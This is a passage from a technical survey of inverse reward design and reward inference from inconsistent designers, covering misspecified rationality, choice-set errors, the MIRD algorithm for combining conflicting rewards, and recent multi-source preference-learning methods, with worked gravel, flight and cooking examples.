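The best fit is near 3.8. At that value, the designer chose correctly in A and B, but in C she took a road with a penalty of 5 when the gravel's penalty would have been 3.8, so the agent treats C as the mistake.

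The agent treats the answer in C as the mistake because $g$ affects the difference between the routes less there than in B. Raising $g$ by 1 changes the difference by 2 points in B, which has two gravel cells, but by only 1 point in C. If C were ten times as long, with a choice between ten gravel cells and 50 road cells, the designer's answer would imply the same limit on $g$, but the best fit would move to just above 5 and the agent would treat the answer in B as the mistake instead.

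This is sensible if the designer makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but it is a poor rule if she had a reason for her answer. Suppose the robot was carrying something fragile in C and no feature measures the load. All three answers are then correct, and the answer for C is the one that contains new information. The agent discounts that answer, so it will carry fragile things across gravel.

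The joint probability again shows that something is wrong. The best candidate reaches 0.84 with A and B alone, but only 0.14 when C is added. That is barely more than the 0.125 that the three answers would have if the designer had chosen each one by tossing a coin.

### One misconception counted several times

The product relies on the written rewards being conditionally independent given the true reward. Ratner and colleagues start with a general formula in which each written reward may depend on the others, then drop the dependence as a reasonable simplification. It is reasonable for misclicks, but a designer with a misconception will have it in one environment after another, so the resulting errors are not independent.

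Suppose the intended gravel penalty is 3, but the design software draws gravel routes longer than they are. The designer works on five environments like B, each with a route of two gravel cells and a route of eight road cells, and she takes the road in all five because of the drawing. The agent is choosing between penalties of 3 and 5. One answer favors 5 by about 7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all five answers gives about 22,000 to 1 in favor of 5, although the answers all have the same cause and the agent learns little more from the five than from the first.

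The agent could include the shared cause in its model. If it allows a 5% chance that some misconception makes the designer take the road every time, the five answers favor 5 by only 11 to 1. The 5% is a guess, but even a rough guess keeps the agent from becoming nearly certain. This approach works only for misconceptions that someone has thought of in advance.

Augmented joint design has this problem too, because its formula counts a single written reward once for every environment.

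### Options the designer never considered

The agent treats every option the designer didn't choose as one she rejected, so it draws a false conclusion if she never considered one of them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger pack concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

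The experiments tested the effect in four grid worlds with lava. A simulated person gave the best demonstration from a limited set, but the robot assumed the demonstration came from a different set. The table gives the robot's regret relative to a robot that knew the correct set, so a negative number means the wrong assumption happened to help.

| Was the best option open to the person? | The robot's mistake about the set | Mean regret | Highest regret |
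|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 | not given |
| Yes | Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 | not given |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| No | Adds options the person didn't have | 0.228 | 1.6 |
| No | Both | 2.059 | 24.7 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most wrong assumptions caused no regret. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret. In one example, the person had only two bad routes available and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed she was choosing from a set that contained that route and several shorter ones with even less lava. Her choice was the worst in that set, so the robot concluded that she wanted long routes through lava.

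Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err toward assuming a large set, which makes this reversal less likely. But a large set can also mislead the robot. In another of their experiments, the person considered only routes that end at the goal, because people think of a goal as the place to stop. The robot assumed she had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The regret was 0.666, even though the robot's set included every route she had considered.

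Discrete queries have an advantage here because the agent supplies the options and knows what they are. It can still be wrong about which ones Alice considered if she looks at only two of the five flights and picks the better one. A designer who writes her own reward is harder to model, because she could have chosen any weights but tried only a few dozen slider positions. Software could record those positions, and the agent could compare her final reward with the behaviors she saw. Nobody appears to have tested this for inverse reward design.

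### A wrong value of beta

The 2018 query experiments didn't test how much a wrong $\beta$ hurts performance, because the simulated designer and the agent both used 0.5. Mindermann and colleagues do warn that $\beta$ may have to be tuned to data from each application, whereas most of their other settings made little difference.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated people with different values of the rationality parameter $\beta$ who gave demonstrations, comparisons and stop signals in grid worlds. One agent always assumed that $\beta$ was 1. Another first estimated $\beta$ by asking the person to respond as if each of four known reward functions were their own, five times per function. Using the estimate worked almost as well as using the true value, and much better than assuming 1 when people were very unreliable.

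Overestimating $\beta$ did more harm than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a short proof. If the person makes a choice that loses $\Delta$ points under the true reward, the model gives that choice a probability of at most $\exp(-\beta\Delta)$. For a 2-point loss, this bound is 0.14 when $\beta$ is 1 and 0.00005 when $\beta$ is 5. When $\beta$ is set too high, a single such choice can therefore reduce the posterior probability of the true reward to almost zero.

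Underestimating $\beta$ is safer than overestimating it, but it can still mislead the robot even when the person never errs. Their claim that a low estimate is safe in that case, because the true reward remains the best fit at any $\beta$, is too strong. If the true gravel penalty is 3, a perfect designer takes the road in A, but a penalty of 10 makes that answer more probable than 3 does. With $\beta$ at 0.1, two correct answers weren't enough to keep the robot off the wrong route in B.

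### Errors that aren't random

A better value of $\beta$ describes how often people make mistakes, but not the direction of their biases. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated biased people by changing the equation the simulated people used to plan. Some looked only a few steps ahead, for example, and others overestimated their luck. The agent had to identify the reward from 64 candidates. When it treated a biased person as merely noisy, its beliefs could end up worse than if it had ignored the person's behavior and kept its prior.

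The result reversed when the agent knew the bias. In a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, the driver's behavior provided 1.0 of 2 possible bits of information about the reward when the driver planned three steps ahead, but only 0.006 bits when the driver planned seven. The farsighted driver merged in much the same way under all four rewards, while the shortsighted one behaved differently depending on how much speed mattered. Even when the agent knew only the kind of bias and not its strength, in many cases it did better than with the noise model.

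Ghosal and colleagues are more optimistic about the noise model. They report that fitting $\beta$ improved the learned reward in simulation and in a user study, even when people had systematic biases. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Chan and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 10 for their noise model. Some of the damage they measured may have come from overconfidence in people's answers rather than from assuming the wrong kind of error.

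No model of a designer is perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves two results about this for demonstrations. The discouraging one covers tasks with continuous actions. For any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model and whose most likely actions are exactly those observed, but whose reward the agent gets badly wrong. The squared error in the weights is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate sets of weights. This person is contrived, however, because their behavior departs from the model at exactly the actions the agent saw.

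The encouraging result excludes such people by assuming that the choice probabilities change smoothly with the weights (technically, that they are strongly log-concave, with a constant $c$). The expected error then has a limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde w - w^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{person} \,\|\, \text{model})\right].$$

Here $\tilde w$ stands for the weights the agent infers, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly the model predicts the person's choices. Halving this divergence halves the upper limit on the error. In the flight question with an overnight penalty of 3, the divergence is 0.77 if Alice's $\beta$ is 1 and the agent assumes 5, but 0.28 if hers is 5 and the agent assumes 1. Overestimating her $\beta$ is therefore worse by this measure too.

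The guarantee only partly applies to written rewards. With linear rewards, the designer model is log-concave, but it is strongly log-concave only for weights on which the options differ. The assumption must also hold for the real designer, which nobody can check in advance.

### Checking the fit and asking again

An agent can estimate $\beta$ from the same answers it uses to infer the reward. If it initially considers values of 1 and 5 equally likely, Alice's contradictory answers raise the probability of $\beta = 1$ to 98%. The probability that her overnight penalty is 3 is then 66%, so the contradiction no longer makes the agent nearly certain.

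*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) uses this idea to detect missing features. The robot treats $\beta$ as its confidence in the current situation. If none of its candidate rewards explains what a person does, the estimate of $\beta$ should fall and the posterior should stay spread over all the candidates. The paper examines this prediction in case studies with a seven-jointed robot arm, using demonstrations and corrections from real people.

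The agent can't tell the cause from a low estimate, though. In the gravel example, a $\beta$ of about 0.4 fits the three answers best. The agent would conclude that the designer is careless, when the problem is that the agent lacks a feature for the load. It would then discount everything she has told it, including her correct answers in A and B.

It is also hard to say how bad a fit has to be before the agent should treat it as a problem. If $g$ is 3.8 and $\beta$ is 1, the designer would take the road in C 23% of the time, which is not alarming. With $\beta$ at 5, the best fit is $g = 4$ and the same answer has a probability of 0.7%. The agent will rarely notice a conflict if it assumes the designer is unreliable. If it assumes a reliable designer, it will notice the conflict but draw drastic conclusions if it updates anyway.

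Asking the same question again distinguishes slips from the other causes of inconsistency. If the road in C was a slip, the designer has a 77% probability of choosing the gravel the second time. If she chooses the road again, she probably meant it. But repeating an answer doesn't make it more important than her other answers, so the agent shouldn't simply multiply it into the product. That would move the best fit from 3.8 to 4.3, and the agent would start to attribute the inconsistency to B only because it had asked about C twice.

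Once the agent knows that she stands by her answers in both environments, it could show her B and C side by side and ask what makes the difference. She might then mention the fragile load, which updating on the existing features would not reveal. Freedman and colleagues similarly propose that when a person's choice looks implausible given the options the robot assumed they considered, the robot check with them which options they did consider.

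### Designers who differ

Two people could have given the contradictory answers to the flight question. Suppose one has an overnight penalty of 3 and the other has a penalty of 0, both are very reliable, and each answers the question ten times. An agent that assumes a single reward and a $\beta$ of 5 becomes almost certain that the penalty is 3, and treats the other person's ten correct answers as slips. It favors 3 only because a slip loses 1 point if the penalty is 3 and 2 points if it is 0.

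Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, review how statisticians handle such differences when many people compare language models' answers. A common approach keeps the designer model for two options but gives each person a separate $\beta$, so the agent can discount a careless respondent without discounting everyone. Liu and colleagues note that a single $\beta$ per person is still restrictive, because someone may judge some topics well and others badly. Newer models let reliability depend on the type of question or the person's background.

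All of these models assume that people want the same thing and differ only in how well they choose it. In the flight example, the agent would have to treat one of two perfectly consistent people as unreliable. Personalized models avoid this by letting the reward depend on information about the person. Somebody then has to decide what the agent should aim for, such as the average reward, a separate reward for each group or person, or a compromise everyone can tolerate. Liu and colleagues regard this choice as the central difficulty, and collecting more answers won't settle it.

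The agent can also choose whom to ask. On the flight question, a respondent with a $\beta$ of 1 provides about three times as much information as one with a $\beta$ of 0.5. Asking the most consistent respondents saves effort if everybody wants the same thing, but otherwise the agent learns mainly what those respondents want.

### A region of weights without conflicts

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, avoid conflicts altogether. Their method doesn't use probabilities. The agent keeps the region of all weights that agree with every answer so far, and each new answer cuts off part of it:

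1. The agent finds a central point in the region, for example the one that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of its distances to the boundaries.
2. It invents two trajectories that would be equally good if the weights were at that point. They don't have to be possible in any real environment.
3. The designer says which one is better.
4. The agent discards all the weights that disagree with her.

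The number of questions grows in proportion to $n \log(nR/\epsilon)$, where $n$ is the number of weights, $R$ the size of the initial region and $\epsilon$ the precision required. Extra precision therefore takes few extra questions. Shi and Knox believe their reward design method is the first to guarantee that the region stays free of conflicts. Every cut passes through the inside of the region, so some weights remain whichever way the designer answers, and the agent never asks the same question twice.

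The guarantee holds even if the designer answers at random, so it doesn't show that her answers are correct. With a single unknown weight, the method repeatedly halves an interval. Suppose the gravel penalty is 3 and the agent starts with the range from 0 to 10. It asks whether the penalty is above 5, and the designer correctly answers that it isn't. It then asks about 2.5, and she mistakenly answers that the penalty is lower. The range is now 0 to 2.5, which permanently excludes the correct value. She answers the next eight questions correctly, each time indicating a higher value, and the agent narrows the range to within 0.01 of 2.5.

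A slip on the first question would have been worse. The range would have become 5 to 10 and the agent would have settled on 5, which sends the robot the wrong way in B. Late slips do little harm because the range is already narrow. If the designer answers correctly 95% of the time, the chance of making no slips is 60% over ten answers and 8% over 50. Shi and Knox do not model the designer's errors or report any experiment with people.

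The designer model would have handled that slip at 2.5 better. If each question offers one gravel cell against a varying length of road and $\beta$ is 1, the same ten answers favor a penalty of 3 over 2.5 by about three to one, because the eight later answers all favor a higher penalty and gradually outweigh the mistake. A region with hard boundaries can't be corrected this way, although the software could watch for a designer who keeps giving the same reply, which is a sign of trouble.

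The conflict between B and C would never come up, because the agent wouldn't ask C. After A and B, the region runs from 2 to 4, which already rules out the penalty above 5 that C tests for. If the agent did ask, and the designer chose the road, no weights would remain, and it would be obvious that a single gravel penalty can't describe what she wants. Hard boundaries expose a contradiction much more clearly than a posterior does, but this method never asks a question that could produce one. Using a few questions to retest those boundaries would make the method slightly slower but could reveal a slip or a missing feature.

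## Combining two conflicting rewards: the cooking experiment

When no single reward fits all of the designer's answers, an agent that multiplies probabilities settles on the candidate that requires the smallest mistakes by the designer, and it can become very sure of that candidate. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, want the agent to become less certain instead. In their example, another Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A method that learns from her words confidently infers that she prefers toast, and one that learns from her choices confidently infers that she prefers cake. Perhaps she praised toast to impress her friends, or perhaps she wants to eat better and gives in to cake. At least one method is wrong, but we can't tell which from the two inferred rewards.

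The Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) algorithm takes two rewards and returns a distribution over possible intended rewards. Like inverse reward design, it treats each input reward as evidence about good behavior, but it allows that the two may be right about different tasks.

### Four properties of a good combination

A household robot can't put off baking a cake until it knows how its owner wants the walls painted. It has to do something useful now, avoid closing off options, and ask about its owner's other preferences later. Krasheninnikov and colleagues derive four properties from these needs.

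The distribution should include rewards that mix weights from both inputs. Suppose one reward for booking flights has the right weight for price but the wrong one for layovers, and the other has the reverse. The intended reward then combines the first reward's price weight with the second's layover weight. If errors are rare and independent, one of the two weights for each feature is probably correct, so every such mix should have some probability.

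A combination of two conflicting rewards should also include the trade-offs between them. Suppose the available flights cost 1, 2, 6 and 9 dollars and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours, respectively. Alice said she wants the shortest flight, which gives weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past bookings favor cheap flights, which gives −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. Taking one weight from each reward produces either −1 and −1 or −9 and −9, and both lead to the 2-dollar flight. The 6-dollar flight is best only if an hour is worth between 1.33 and 3 dollars, and neither mix values an hour in that range. An agent that considers every ratio between the two original rewards will see that any of the four flights could be right, and can ask Alice.

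Any behavior that both input rewards produce should also result from the rewards in the combined distribution. If both inputs lead the robot to wash dishes with soap, the robot shouldn't have to ask about soap. In the strict version, any feature whose total is the same under both inputs must have that total under every reward in the distribution. The medium version applies only if all feature totals are the same under both inputs. The weak version applies only if every mix of the inputs' weights also produces the same behavior.

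Finally, the two behaviors should be about equally likely. If 95 of 100 sampled rewards favor toast and five favor cake, an agent that protects its options in proportion to their probability has little reason to preserve its ability to bake a cake.

### How the algorithm works

MIRD produces one sample of the intended reward as follows:

1. Draw a mixing proportion $b$ between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. Each comes from an agent that optimizes the first reward with probability $b$, and otherwise from one that optimizes the second.
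3. Infer a single reward that explains the whole set, as if one person had demonstrated all of it.

Repeating these steps with new values of $b$ gives the distribution. The third step uses maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that a demonstrator usually takes the better action but sometimes a worse one. This method finds reward weights for which the agent's average feature totals match those of the demonstrations. If 70% of the simulated trajectories end with cake and 30% with toast, an agent with the inferred reward makes cake about 70% of the time.

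In the experiments, the distribution of $b$ was weighted toward the extremes, so about 41% of draws fell within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Many samples therefore nearly reproduce the behavior of one input.

MIRD has the strict agreement property because, if both inputs lead to the same total for some feature, the simulated trajectories have that total too. It is balanced because each input is equally likely to supply a trajectory. But it lacks the other two properties because it never simulates the behavior that a mix of weights would produce.

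### The worst-case guarantee

Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that following any reward from the distribution earns at least as much intended reward as following the worse of the two inputs. Let $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ be the average feature totals that the two inputs produce. A sampled reward produces $b\phi_1 + (1-b)\phi_2$, and because the intended reward is linear in the features,

$$w^{*\top}\big(b\,\phi_1 + (1-b)\,\phi_2\big) = b\, w^{*\top}\phi_1 + (1-b)\, w^{*\top}\phi_2 \;\ge\; \min\big(w^{*\top}\phi_1,\; w^{*\top}\phi_2\big).$$

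If the intended reward is 4 for cake and 1 for toast, the agent earns between 1 and 4 on average. A similar bound holds whatever the intended weights are, so nobody has to know which input is wrong, but the guarantee helps little if both inputs are bad.

The guarantee requires the intended reward to be linear in the same features. The agent also has to plan with the same degree of randomness that the inference assumed, and follow one sampled reward, since the proof doesn't cover the average of many. The proof treats the feature totals of the simulated trajectories as exact, although totals from a small set will differ from the average by chance. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) uses similar geometry to find safe behavior from safe demonstrations, and shrinks the set of allowed behaviors to make up for such estimation errors.

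The most restrictive condition is that the agent has to act in the environment where MIRD simulated the trajectories. The flight example shows why. With $b$ at one half, about half the simulated bookings are the 1-dollar flight and half are the 9-dollar flight. Someone who disliked cost and flying time equally would prefer either of the flights in between. The only linear rewards that explain the bookings have *positive* weights on both price and duration. With equal positive weights, the 1-dollar and 9-dollar flights tie at 10 points, ahead of the others at 7 and 8. The agent is safe with the original list because it books flights that one of the inputs would have chosen. But if a new list included a 20-dollar flight that takes 12 hours, the agent would book that one.

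### Mixing the weights feature by feature

A variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features", simulates trajectories from every combination that takes each weight from one input or the other, instead of only from the two inputs. Its distribution covers mixed weights and intermediate trade-offs, but keeps only the weak version of agreement. The number of combinations doubles with each weight on which the inputs differ, so 20 such weights give over a million.

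The guarantee also becomes weaker. By the same argument, a sampled reward does no worse than the worst mix, but a mix can be worse than both inputs. If each input gets a different weight wrong, one of the mixes contains both errors.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare both versions with five simpler methods that work on the weights directly:

| Method | Mixed weights | Intermediate trade-offs | Agreement | Balance |
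|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two rewards | No | No | Medium | No |
| Gaussian centered between them | Yes | Yes | None | No |
| Convex combinations of the inputs | No | No | Medium | Roughly |
| Convex combinations of all mixes | Yes | Yes | Weak | Roughly |
| One mix chosen at random | Yes | No | Weak | Yes |
| MIRD | No | No | Strict | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes |

Adding the two rewards gives a single reward with no uncertainty, so the agent has nothing to ask about. The sum can also lose a behavior that both rewards lead to. Suppose one reward counts clean plates and the other counts clean glasses, and the robot can wash ten plates with soap, wash ten glasses with soap, or rinse eight of each without soap. Either reward alone leads the robot to use soap, but under the sum it rinses without soap, because rinsing scores 16 and each soap option scores 10.

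A convex combination is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and add up to one. An even average of the plate and glass rewards has the same flaw as their sum. In the flight example, convex combinations cover every ratio of price to time. But with more features, all the trade-offs shift together as weight moves from one input reward to the other, so many combinations of trade-offs never occur.

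The Gaussian covers every possible reward, but its width is set by hand. It is just as wide when the inputs agree as when they conflict.

### Cake, toast or pasta

The experiments use a small grid world in which the agent can turn flour into dough, and dough into either cake or avocado toast. It can also make pasta, but only directly from flour. None of these steps can be undone, so making dough rules out pasta.

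The agent chooses its actions with a modified version of a planner from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), which avoids side effects by preserving the agent's ability to pursue other rewards. Let $Q_w(s,a)$ be the total reward under weights $w$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible. The cost of an action in lost options is

$$\text{loss}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[\max\big(Q_w(s, \text{wait}) - Q_w(s,a),\; 0\big)\right],$$

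and the agent picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\text{loss}(s,a)$. The original planner penalizes whole plans that would cause a loss. The modified one subtracts the loss only when the agent is about to act, so the agent can start on a plan and stop just before the step that closes off an option.

In the main test, one input reward gives cake a weight of 3 and toast 0, and the other gives toast 3 and cake 0. Both give pasta a weight of 1. Adding the rewards led the agent to make cake or toast right away. With MIRD or convex combinations of the inputs, it made dough, which can be used for cake or toast but not pasta. With MIRD-IF and the other three methods, it kept the flour.

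No distribution can both cover all mixes of the weights and satisfy strict agreement, so which of these is right depends on the property one wants. One mix combines the 0 for cake with the 0 for toast, so its best dish is pasta. Covering all mixes requires including this reward, but strict agreement requires excluding it because neither input leads to any pasta.

What the agent should do depends on how the two input rewards went wrong. If each exaggerates one dish, Alice may want pasta, and the agent should keep the flour. If each is right on some occasions, she never wants pasta, and the agent should make the dough. The input rewards are the same in both cases, so whoever chooses the method for combining them has to judge which kind of error is more likely.

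In another test, both rewards favored cake. The experimenters wrote one of them. The other came from a method that infers what people want from the state in which they left the kitchen, which already contained a cake, and it gave cake a weight of about 0.1. Every method of combining the rewards except the Gaussian led the agent to make another cake. The Gaussian for the cake weight had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which puts the probability of a negative weight at about 22%. The agent using it therefore avoided making another cake in case it was unwanted.

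The last test examined balance. One input gave toast a weight of 1, and the other gave cake a weight that varied from 0.01 to 0.7. Pasta was worth nothing in either, so the agent should make dough and stop. Adding the rewards always led to toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the most robust, because the simulated trajectories include making a cake whether it is worth 0.1 or 0.7. Convex combinations depend directly on the weights, so with a cake weight of 0.1, only about 20% of the sampled averages favor cake.

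MIRD-IF did slightly worse than MIRD here, because two of the four mixes favor toast and only one favors cake. Both methods sometimes led the agent to do nothing. If all the simulated trajectories in a sample show toast, the inferred reward can have a negative weight on cake and dough instead of zero, and the agent then avoids the dough.

Stopping at the dough is useful only if somebody then answers a question, and nobody does in these tests. At the discount factor of 0.98 used in the experiments, each extra step of waiting reduces a dish's value by roughly 2%, so without an answer the agent would keep waiting. The tests cover a single kitchen, with five random seeds per result. They show that the methods behave as the theory predicts, but don't measure how often each would help in practice.

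### Rewards written for separate environments

MIRD doesn't directly fit a designer who uses independent design. It runs both rewards in the same environment, but Ratner and colleagues treat each written reward as evidence only about the environment it was written for.

For example, the gravel penalties of 10 for environment A and 1.5 for environment B are compatible. But if MIRD runs both rewards in B, the robot takes the road under the reward for A and crosses the gravel under the reward for B. The agent becomes unsure about a choice the designer was clear about. The guarantee doesn't help, because the worse of the two inputs in B is the reward she wrote for A. Multiplying the probabilities avoids this problem.

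Environment C requires a penalty above 5 because of the fragile load, which conflicts with B, where the penalty must be below 4. When no penalty explains all three answers well, the agent could infer one distribution from A and B, another from A and C, and keep both with equal probability. It would go ahead when both lead to the same route, and ask when they don't. This adaptation of the idea behind MIRD would keep the agent from dismissing the answer in C as a mistake, but it is untested.

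Krasheninnikov and colleagues name active questions as the main subject for future work, and they didn't test the intermediate trade-offs because these matter mostly for such questions. Strict agreement could be a problem when asking them. In the main cooking test, no reward in MIRD's distribution leads to pasta. If Alice answered that she wanted pasta, every candidate would fit badly, and further answers couldn't raise the probability of a reward that started at zero. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore suggest a softer version of the agreement property.

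Computation is another obstacle. Each sample takes a complete run of inverse reinforcement learning, which they expect could be prohibitively expensive in realistic environments.

### Methods from 2024 to 2026

Researchers still multiply probabilities. *MAVRL* (2026), for instance, gives each type of human feedback its own likelihood and infers one shared reward from all of them.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, calculate how much regret can result from ignoring disagreement. In each of $K$ rounds, $M$ sources compare two trajectories. Each source's answer probabilities may differ from an ideal source's by up to $\omega$ in total over all rounds. The total regret of their algorithm grows as $\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. Treating every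 answer as unbiased can lead to regret of the order of $\omega\sqrt{K}$. With 10,000 rounds, four sources and an $\omega$ of 10, and ignoring constants, that regret is 1,000, compared with 60 for their algorithm. Adding sources reduces only the first term of their algorithm's regret, so it stops helping once $\omega$ dominates.

An agent could also learn which sources to trust. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) give each source a trust value between −1 and 1, and the agent reverses the answers of sources with negative values. In simulations with ten sources, the agent learned the right reward instead of its opposite about 99% of the time when reliable sources outnumbered adversarial ones. It did so at near chance when the two groups were equal, and it learned the opposite reward when adversarial sources were the majority. With one of four simulated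 sources always wrong, a robot learned to sweep an object into a hole with about 85% success, roughly twice the rate of the next best method. But this method can't resolve a conflict between two rewards, because neither side has a majority.

It also assumes that all sources judge the same thing. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) considers answers that depend on something the agent can't see. Earlier methods gave each state a range of possible values to reflect this. The paper points out that these methods lose the information about which answers came from the same person, and so about which preferences belong together.

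*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents the most promising of these methods for an inconsistent designer. The method sets a limit on how much reward each demonstrator may have lost compared with the best behavior, and keeps every reward function that satisfies all the limits. It doesn't require most demonstrators to be reliable or any one of them to be near-perfect.

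The same idea works for the gravel conflict. If each of the designer's choices may have lost up to 1 point, B allows penalties up to 4.5 and C allows penalties from 4 upward, so penalties from 4 to 4.5 fit both. If the limit is below two thirds of a point, no penalty fits both, and the conflict is obvious. The outcome therefore depends on a limit that someone has to choose. The result is also a compromise that treats both answers as slightly wrong, whereas MIRD would preserve both behaviors.

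Kim and colleagues tested their method in a grid world with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. They measured how far the best behavior under the learned reward fell short of optimal. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy inference, which is closely related to the inference in MIRD, it stayed at about 0.55, because that method fits the pooled behavior of demonstrators who were mostly wrong. In a test where a language model learned to judge sequences of calculator commands, the learned reward scored the correct sequence above a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for maximum entropy. These demonstrators had gaps in their knowledge but shared a goal, so the results don't show what happens when people want different things.

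However the agent arrives at a broad distribution, it still has to act on it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, study this problem for language models trained on human preferences. They show that several common rules are special cases of one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\tau}\right].$$

A very large $\tau$ gives the average reward, and a very small one gives the worst case. Keeping only the first two terms of the formula's series expansion gives the average minus a multiple of the variance, which is the rule Liampas used. That rule gave unfamiliar terrain worth −1 or −9 a score of −21, which is below the terrain's worst case and below a detour worth −12. This can't happen with the full formula, because an option's score is never below its worst case. With the matching value of $\tau$, 0.5, the terrain scores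 −8.65 and the agent crosses it.
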